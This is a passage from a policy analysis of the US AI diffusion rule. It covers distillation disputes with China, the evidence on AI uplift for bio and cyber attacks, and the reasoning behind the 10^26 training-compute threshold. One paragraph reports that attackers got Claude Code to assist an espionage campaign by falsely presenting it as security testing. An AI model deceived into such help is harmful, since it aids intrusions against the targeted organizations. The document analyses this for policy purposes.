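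The Chinese government replied the next day. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation was a common practice, including among American companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) summarizes a longer statement, in which the ministry added that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

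The ministry was right that distillation is a common technique, and Anthropic and the US agencies accept this. They object to fraudulent accounts, broken terms of service and evasion of regional limits. Those limits were the companies' own policy and did not come from the BIS rule.

### How far distillation weakens the control

Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. It said that the rapid progress of Chinese companies looks like a failure of the controls only because outsiders cannot see how much of that progress came from American models. It added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, that is a reason to control chips, but a much weaker reason to control weights, because the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its models did not need the weights to do so.

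BIS anticipated distillation in its method of counting operations. Under the ten percent test for machine-written data, the operations that went into Claude could have counted toward the total for a closed model trained largely on Claude's private answers, putting that model over the threshold. If the developer had used chips under American jurisdiction, it would then have needed a license to pass the weights on. But BIS had little means of enforcing this inside China, and a developer could avoid the requirement by publishing its weights, as DeepSeek did with R1.

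Developers have their own defenses against distillation. Anthropic described software that looks for suspicious patterns of prompts, stricter checks on new accounts, and exchanges of information with other companies. The US agencies advised developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Developers can use this tactic only to a limited extent, because distillers' prompts often look like those of ordinary customers, and a customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers.

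Distillation is still a poor substitute in some respects for stealing the weights, which gives the thief the whole model at once. A distiller gets only the skills it asked about, has to pay to train a model on the answers, and has to start again when the developer releases something better. An API with working safeguards will also refuse many of the dangerous requests that worried BIS. For a well-funded competitor that mainly wants a model that can write software, API access may be nearly as useful as the weights. But a terrorist group without the chips or engineers to train a model could do little with millions of stored answers, so stolen weights would be far more valuable to it.

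## What catastrophic misuse did the rule fear, and on what evidence?

A stolen model is only as dangerous as its abilities. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security named four harms that it expected from more capable models:

- people without specialist training could find it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction
- attackers could mount powerful cyber operations
- foreign armed forces and intelligence services could put advanced AI to work
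- governments could use AI to abuse human rights, for example through mass surveillance

BIS gave a worked example only for weapons. It wrote that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could offer protocols and help with troubleshooting, allowing non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons cheaply.

For the rest, BIS relied on other parts of the government. It attributed the whole list to the February 2024 annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on weapons, and quoted President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on the wider dangers of misuse.

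### The intelligence assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) covers topics ranging from the war in Ukraine to fentanyl, and only a small part of it is about AI. It supports some of BIS's four claims much more strongly than others.

| Harm named by BIS | What the intelligence agencies wrote in February 2024 |
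|---|---|
| Weapons within reach of non-experts | One sentence lists "new chemical weapons" among AI's possible unintended consequences; non-experts do not come up |
| Powerful cyber operations | The same sentence lists computer viruses generated by AI |
| Military and intelligence use | China's military was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems, and China was rapidly improving its AI for intelligence work |
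| Mass surveillance | Chinese AI companies already led the world in mass surveillance technology |

BIS therefore claimed more support from the assessment than it gives on the harm BIS stressed most. Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies warned that advances in fields such as synthetic biology could enable new biological threats, and that extremists were circulating instructions for toxic weapons online, but they did not connect either warning to AI. A reader could combine these passages into something like BIS's claim, and the American Institute of Physics's *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* also describes the agencies as worried about wider access to weapons of mass destruction. BIS may have had better evidence in classified form, since the intelligence agencies offer policymakers classified briefings on the same subjects and the October memorandum has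 a classified annex, but the public can't check either.

The evidence on military use and surveillance is much firmer, but it gives weaker support for controlling weights, because China was already doing both with its own technology. BIS had already given the military reason when it restricted chips in October 2022. It expected foreign armed forces to use advanced AI for faster decisions, logistics, radar, jamming and autonomous weapons, none of which requires stolen chatbot weights.

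Armed forces have some use for language models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the military, had built a tool for military intelligence on an early Llama model from Meta with 13 billion weights. By BIS's formula for counting operations, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Meta had also released the weights, so the researchers did not need to steal them.

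### The Homeland Security report

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its report in late April 2024, and the department released it in June, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

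The Department of Homeland Security wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by improving attackers' ability to plan and carry out such attacks, as Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) reported. BIS represented this fairly, keeping the word "may" when it cited the department. Axios reported in *DHS* (2024) that the department had also found that some chemical and biological AI models at the time had high failure rates, made things up and relied on doubtful data. The department expected further development to improve their accuracy.

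Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in a podcast on Audioboom that her staff spoke to every major developer of large language models, allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, then took their findings to the rest of the government. This was a reasonable way to learn what informed people feared, and the developers knew their models better than anyone else. But the result was a survey of expert opinion, and the developers and officials consulted often drew on the same few experiments.

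### The memorandum and its tests

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Biden wrote that current and near-future AI systems "could pose" significant risks, including from deliberate misuse. He did not describe evidence for this, and most of the relevant section consists of orders to collect it.

The deadlines ran from 24 October 2024. The National Security Agency had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much AI models could help with offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to seek a similar ability for nuclear and radiological risks. The AI Safety Institute had until late April to test at least two advanced models for dangerous abilities before their release, if developers cooperated. For chemical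 and biological weapons, the agencies only had to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, by late May. The institute's first report to the President on its findings was due in July.

BIS issued the diffusion rule on the 81st day, before any of these deadlines. The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart had already tested two models together in late 2024, but the program meant to show officials how dangerous advanced models were had barely begun when BIS decided which ones to control.

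### From "may" to "will"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated the risk with more certainty than its sources had. Homeland Security and the President had described misuse that might happen, but BIS wrote that government experts had determined that models, as their capabilities improve, "will enable malicious actors" to do things that pose profound risks to national security. Its press release repeated the forecast, again with "will".

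BIS wrote that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold, "have shown concerning capabilities", and that technical experts across the government agreed the next generation would "significantly reduce the barriers" to threatening activities. It cited no study for either statement and did not say which capabilities had caused concern.

Officials had good reason to act on a forecast, because if they wait until a model has helped somebody make a weapon, copies of its weights may already be impossible to recover. Export controls have always involved some guessing about what a buyer could do later. But BIS's forecast gave no date, no probability and no measure of the barriers it expected to fall. Nobody could tell afterwards whether it had come true, and an exporter who disagreed had nothing specific to rebut.

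Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. By January 2025, two well-known experiments had measured uplift in planning a biological attack.

### What the experiments showed by January 2025

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND exercise in which researchers played the attackers. Fifteen teams of three people each worked on one of four scenarios (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Every team could use the internet, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan, and experts then judged whether it would work.

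None of the plans was viable, and access to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference. If anything, the teams with chatbots did slightly worse, according to the AI news site DailyAI. RAND reported in the abstract that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

That wording is more careful than the conclusion Walsh quoted, that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this was an overstatement because the researchers had looked only at planning. The experiment also had only one team per chatbot in each scenario, so a single skilled person could change a result. The researchers acknowledged that differences in the teams' backgrounds had affected the scores, as the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* noted. Mouton warned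 that later models might close the gap in knowledge that the tested models had not.

In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger test, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. OpenAI gave the biologists who used GPT-4 a version that would answer sensitive questions, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

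Judges scored the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. The results fit poorly with BIS's concern about non-experts, because the biologists gained more than the students. Some of that difference may be because the biologists used an unrestricted version of the model.

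Newer models were somewhat more capable by the time of the rule. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it rated the model a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons. It had found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but had not found that it could enable non-experts to do so.

Much less experimental work addressed cyber attacks, although the results were easier to interpret. In December 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in practice systems. It solved 18 (45 percent), while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14 (35 percent). This was clear progress, but solving an exercise is much easier than carrying out a powerful offensive operation against a defended network.

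The public evidence in January 2025 showed that models were improving at relevant tasks but gave would-be attackers little or no measurable help. It was consistent with BIS's forecast but did not establish it.

### A laboratory trial

Both of the 2024 biology studies were limited because participants only had to write, while laboratory biology depends heavily on practical skill. Hong and colleagues tested practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026.

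In the summer of 2025, a study randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups of about equal size to carry out a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it.

With nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have somewhat reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

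For the models of mid-2025, the trial rules out the most alarming reading of BIS's forecast, in which a chatbot turns an untrained person into a competent laboratory worker. A modest benefit remains possible and would still matter if it applied to many people. The trial can't show what later models can do.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The trial was small and Anthropic ran it itself, but a gain that large is hard to reconcile with RAND's result from early 2024 unless models had improved considerably in between. Together with Hong's trial, it suggests that by 2025 AI was lowering the barrier of knowledge much faster than the barrier of practical skill.

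### What developers declared

Several developers have written safety policies that tie stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards for this threshold when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

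OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, which it defines as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

These declarations carry some weight because they lost the companies money and frustrated customers, since safeguards also block some legitimate biologists. They don't measure harm, however. Each company decided that it could no longer show its model was safe, without having shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI's definition calls for comparing novices with and without the model, and Hong's trial, about the closest published test of that kind, found no clear advantage.

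Expert opinion shifted over the same period. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published in August 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said recent assessments placed models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI had used the same phrase about its own models in February, a month after the diffusion rule came out. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that several participants at a meeting on AI and biology thought general-purpose language models could already make relevant knowledge and problem-solving available to more people, possibly including malicious ones.

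### The cyber evidence

The case for BIS's forecast is stronger for cyber attacks than for biology. Researchers can test hacking directly, because the whole task takes place on a computer and a model can attempt it on its own.

Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. During 2025 it also tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. By 2026, developers had declared that their models had reached the developers' own cyber thresholds as well as their biological ones.

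Cyber misuse has also happened outside a laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check this.

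If Anthropic's account is right, it supports one of BIS's four fears, but the control on weights would not have prevented the campaign. The attackers used the model through ordinary accounts, which the rule did not cover, and got it to help by falsely presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic could detect the activity and close the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a stolen copy of the model.

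### Does any of this point to 10^26?

None of the government documents that BIS cited for the four harms contains the 10^26 threshold. The intelligence agencies gave no figure for training operations, and the memorandum defines a frontier model by its performance on benchmarks and similar assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI also define their danger thresholds by what a model can do.

No experiment connects the 10^26 threshold to harm. To show a connection, researchers would have to compare models on either side of it and find a jump in uplift, or at least a steady rise that passes some unacceptable level near there. RAND did not name the chatbots it tested. OpenAI tested GPT-4, which the research organization Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. Hong's team compared people with and without AI help, and developers rarely disclose how many operations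 they used to train the models of 2025.

BIS's argument depends on two links. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more useful to an attacker. There is good evidence for the first link among models of similar design. The cyber results support the second, since scores on hacking tasks have risen along with general ability. But both trends are gradual. They can justify more concern about a model trained with 10^26 operations than about one trained with 10^25, but they would fit a threshold at 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 equally well.

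The 10^26 threshold is especially ill-suited to BIS's own example of misuse. BIS illustrated the danger with models trained on chemical or biological data, which are usually much smaller than general chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations, or one percent of the threshold. Biden's 2023 executive order had allowed for this with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but BIS kept to a single threshold.

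A general chatbot may still be the greater worry in the hands of the people BIS had in mind, because it can explain each step and answer follow-up questions, whereas a protein model returns sequences and structures that mean little to an untrained person. If the main danger is that novices will get patient expert advice, the largest general models are the right ones to watch. But BIS neither stated nor defended the assumption that those models help novices most.

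## Why was the line drawn at 10^26 training operations?

BIS gave two reasons for the 10^26 threshold. It considered training operations a fair guide to how good a model is, and it thought models below 10^26 were already too widespread to control. Strong research supports the first reason. The second explains why BIS did not set the threshold lower, but not why it chose 10^26 over a higher number.

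### What BIS argued

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called training operations "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", citing evidence compiled by AI researchers. It acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether to use extra computation for more weights or more data, but wrote that they broadly agree that a model of a given architecture performs better the more operations go into training it. Developers also set a "compute budget", a number of operations, before they start training. BIS expected that better measures of capability might appear and promised to consider them.

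BIS wrote that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them "would be ineffective". It expected the danger to come from the "next generation" of models, those at the threshold. The argument about foreign sources is standard in export control, and Congress wrote in the Export Control Reform Act that controls are generally less effective when the United States alone controls goods that are widely available elsewhere.

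This argument is convincing for only some models below the threshold. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so requiring a license for models of that quality would have achieved little. But Google never published the weights of Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Copies in Google's own data centers abroad did not make the model available to foreign governments. BIS itself judged that developers closely guarded their best closed weights, and that secret methods let them get more capability from the same number of operations.

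A threshold of 4 × 10^25 would therefore have covered a few closed American models that foreign buyers could not get elsewhere. BIS did not explain why it left them out. One likely reason is that officials and companies had been using 10^26 for over a year.

### Why more training makes a better model

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, text and operations. Each tenfold increase in training operations cut the loss by roughly a tenth. Such regularities, called scaling laws, let a developer train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it.

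The disagreement that BIS mentioned is over how to divide a given number of training operations between model size and training text. Kaplan's team favored very large models trained on comparatively little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By BIS's formula, both took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60 percent for Gopher.

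Hoffmann's team concluded that developers should increase weights and training text in proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model that reaches 10^26 operations has about 900 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens of training text. The comparison also shows that models trained with the same number of operations can differ noticeably, even when the same company trains them within a few months of each other.

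The curve does not change abruptly at 10^26. At the rate Kaplan's team found, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations has a loss only about one percent lower than one trained with 9 × 10^25, but only the first would have needed a license. Loss measures general skill at prediction, so a model may acquire a particular ability, such as finding a flaw in a program, earlier or later than its loss would suggest. Researchers cannot reliably forecast when.

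### Counting the operations in real models

For a language model that uses all its weights on every token, BIS's formula comes to six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta published the same figure. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth as many.

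Many newer models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides the weights into groups and uses only some of the groups for each token. For these models, the formula should count only the weights used per token. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion weights in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times the correct figure.

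Outsiders who do not know these figures often multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time instead, which can also mislead. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip that can perform almost 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At full speed, that would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. The real count was about a third of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. BIS avoided this problem by counting the operations that training requires, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations".

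Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how operations are counted. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step, which some engineers count as one operation and others as two. BIS counted it as two, so a developer who counted it as one could have trained a model with almost 2 × 10^26 operations by BIS's count and believed it was below the threshold.

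### Where the number came from

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a level above which a general-purpose model might have dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether White House officials took the number from this paper. That month, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that covered models more powerful than any then released.

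President Biden put 10^26 into policy with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). He was concerned about "dual-use foundation models", which he defined as general models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example he gave was models that made it substantially easier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons.

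That definition is hard to apply to a model that a company has not yet trained, so Biden also set a threshold for the number of operations used in training. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds would apply until the Commerce Department defined technical conditions in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Biden did not explain why he chose either number.

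He also applied the 10^26 threshold to hacking. Until Commerce decided otherwise, officials were to presume that a model above that level, trained on a large enough cluster, could help with malicious cyber activity. The number makes more sense as a general marker of size, because it would be a coincidence if the risks of weapons and hacking both became serious at exactly the same count. The order's cluster threshold, 10^20 operations a second, fits this reading. A cluster with that theoretical speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days, or in about a month at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama.

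In January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It therefore knew more about future training runs than it could publish. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system of quarterly notifications (Federal Register, 2024). BIS kept the 10^26 threshold and moved the biological models, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey. It asked for comments on the thresholds and expected to update them as the technology advanced.

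The proposal contains the clearest official comparison of 10^26 with existing models. Citing Epoch AI's list of large models, BIS wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It was explaining why the proposal would not burden small businesses. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the survey would take respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total.

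The September statement is some evidence for WilmerHale's claim that BIS believed no existing model met the terms of the new control, but it includes the qualifier "virtually" and was four months old when the diffusion rule came out.

California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million if one dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper than that, a model would need more than 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, so the effective threshold would rise without any action by officials. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized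 ones might prove just as dangerous or more so.

The European Union chose a number ten times lower. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The European Commission explained in 2023 that this level captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the American threshold. Both governments appear to have set their thresholds by reference to the same few models, but the United States was aiming at their successors.

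| Measure | Threshold | What happened to a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological sequence data) | The developer reported to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | more than 10^25 | The developer had to assess and reduce risks, but could argue that the model posed no systemic risk |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | more than 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | The developer would have needed a safety plan |
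| BIS reporting proposal, September 2024 | more than 10^26 | The developer would have notified BIS every quarter |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10^26 or more, closed weights only | The developer would have needed a license or an exception to export the weights |

No American document derives 10^26 from a measured danger. The evidence suggests that officials chose a round number above every model they knew of, expecting the next generation to reach it. This was a sensible way to decide who should fill in a survey, since a company included by mistake would lose only some staff time. In the diffusion rule, BIS attached much heavier consequences to the same number without offering new evidence for it.

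### A first filter or a final test?

Policy researchers call such limits compute thresholds, "compute" meaning computing power. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training operations are the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because the count correlates with capability, is known early and can be checked by outsiders. But they considered it an imperfect guide to risk and recommended it only as an initial filter. Models that crossed the threshold would undergo evaluations and risk assessments, and officials would base decisions about restrictions on the results.

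*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the number of training operations is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, which is itself an imperfect guide to the harm it will cause. Harm also depends on who uses the model and what defenses they meet. The paper therefore advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on an operation count, but says a count can be used to trigger closer scrutiny and some precautionary security measures.

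Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024. She pointed out that no model in use met the threshold in Biden's order, so the government was acting on a belief about future models and ignoring the harms of existing ones. She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She proposed thresholds that change as the field does, and an index combining computation with other measures of risk.

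Both sides agree that officials should not judge a model by its training operations alone. They disagree about how much risk a filter based on that count would miss. Heim and Koessler's case depends on the most dangerous abilities appearing first in the largest models. If dangerous abilities often appear first in small or efficient models, Hooker is right that officials who rely on the count will focus on the wrong models.

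The diffusion rule used the count both to trigger precautions and to make high-stakes decisions. For companies based in the United States or the listed allies, crossing the threshold mostly meant storing exported weights securely, a kind of precaution that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* would allow a count to trigger. A Brazilian or Indian company that wanted a copy faced a presumption of denial, and BIS did not require any test of whether the model was dangerous.

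### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer training operations. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the number needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

At the central rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using 1.25 × 10^25. Across the range, the figure runs from about 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. If BIS was right that 10^26 operations in early 2025 would produce a dangerous model, then by 2027 a developer could probably produce an equally dangerous one with a training run well below the threshold.

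BIS could accept this to some extent because it was trying to control only the most advanced models. It expected increasingly powerful models to become available from foreign sources, and it thought controls on less advanced models would not work. On that view, a capability can no longer be controlled once it is cheap to produce. However, this undercuts the use of 10^26 as a marker of danger, since a model that can help make a weapon is no less dangerous because newer models exist.

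Some researchers have suggested counting "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If methods have become four times as efficient since a base year, 3 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler considered this among the alternatives to a plain count. But a regulator would need to measure each developer's gains, which is difficult because the most efficient methods are trade secrets. The first draft of SB 1047 took a similar approach, covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later dropped that clause, which would have left developers guessing whether a small, efficient model was covered.

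### Small models trained on biology

An operation count reveals little about the risks of specialized models such as Evo 2, a DNA model published in February 2025 by the Arc Institute, an American research organization, and its partners. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. BIS's formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, around two percent of the 10^26 threshold but more than 20 times Biden's threshold for biological models. BIS left that lower threshold out of the diffusion rule. As a safety measure, the developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. Replacing some of the training data with an equal amount of these genomes would have made the model's risks very different without changing the number of operations.

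A lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would have covered academic projects, but most of their developers publish their weights, and the diffusion rule exempted published weights. BIS would also have had to decide when a model trained on both text and biological sequences counts as biological.

### Computation at use

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

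This creates two kinds of computation that the scaling laws of 2020 did not address. The operations spent on reinforcement learning are training, so they counted under ECCN 4E091. The entry does not mention the operations a model spends writing its practice attempts, but BIS counted operations used to generate machine-written training data in other cases, so it probably would have counted these too. A developer could therefore train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, improve its reasoning with another 2 × 10^25, and need a license.

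The threshold did not count the operations a model uses to answer users, although these can also make it more capable. In December 2024, three weeks before the diffusion rule came out, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The same model, with the same count of training operations, scored 75.7 percent in one setting and 87.5 percent in another that used 172 times as much computation on the puzzles.

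Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in February 2025 that if this trend continued, it could derail regulation based on training compute. He also thought it would make it less important to secure closed models' weights, because thieves would need a great many chips to get a stolen model's best performance. On this view, reasoning models weaken the case for the 10^26 threshold and strengthen the case for controlling chips. The effect is smaller for tasks where a few good answers are enough, such as troubleshooting one step of a laboratory procedure, because a small group could rent the computation it needs.

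### Testing the models instead

Counting operations gives a government that wants to supervise training a figure it can know in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that testing what each model can do would be more direct, but that developers often learn of a model's capabilities only after training it, or even after releasing it. The paper adds that a compute threshold places little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

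The argument about timing is weaker for an export control. Nobody can export weights before training produces them, and by then a developer can test the model. The US AI Safety Institute had tested o1 before BIS issued the rule. But other parts of the diffusion rule needed a figure in advance. BIS expected cloud providers to ask questions when they helped a foreign company's subsidiary train a controlled model. Before training, a provider cannot test the model, but it can see how many chips the customer has rented and for how long.

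Counting operations also lets BIS relate its limits on chips to its limits on models, because it can estimate from shipping records how long a buyer would need to reach the threshold. A capability test would not allow a comparable estimate. At the efficiency Meta achieved, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 81 million hours on an H100. The 1,700 or so chips that a buyer could import in a year without a license would need more than five years to do it.

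Tests can also miss dangerous abilities, because the results depend on how skillfully the testers question the model and whether its safeguards are switched off. Even a randomized trial can be inconclusive, as Hong's team found with its novices. A developer that tests its own model also has a reason to find it harmless, whereas auditors can check a count of operations against training records. Exporters can work out in advance whether a count will exceed 10^26, and the Export Control Reform Act directs BIS to make its rules predictable.

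The benchmark comparison that BIS used to exclude weaker closed models was already hard for exporters to apply, and a full test of how dangerous a model is would have needed far more detail.

These are good reasons to start with a count, but they do not explain why BIS did not then let developers submit test results for models above 10^26 and remove controls on those that proved harmless. Developers could use a classification request only to show that a model was no more capable than one already published. A large model trained to forecast the weather would have stayed under control even if it contained no information about weapons or hacking.

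## How fast did the rule expect AI to grow, and was it right?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected training runs to keep growing quickly, which would bring more models over the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations each year. BIS wrote that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude over the past decade and were still increasing it "by several multiples each year". It added that they planned, by 2030, to build clusters many times larger than any in existence and to train models with many times more operations than the largest yet released.

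BIS gave no figures for how fast it expected models to grow. It did limit how many chips foreign data center operators could own in each quarter through 2027, and those limits are the closest thing in the rule to a dated forecast of AI growth.

### The forecast in chips

BIS offered larger chip allowances to operators that passed a security review. Approved companies from the United States and the listed allies could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7 percent in any one of the other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These limits were shares of each company's own total and would have grown with it, so BIS did not need to predict growth to set them.

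BIS gave approved operators from other countries a fixed amount of TPP for each country where they built, and raised the amount over time. It based the schedule on an analysis of the size of cluster needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters were likely to grow over three years. It wanted the operators' clusters to stay about "12 months, or one generation" behind those needed for the most advanced models.

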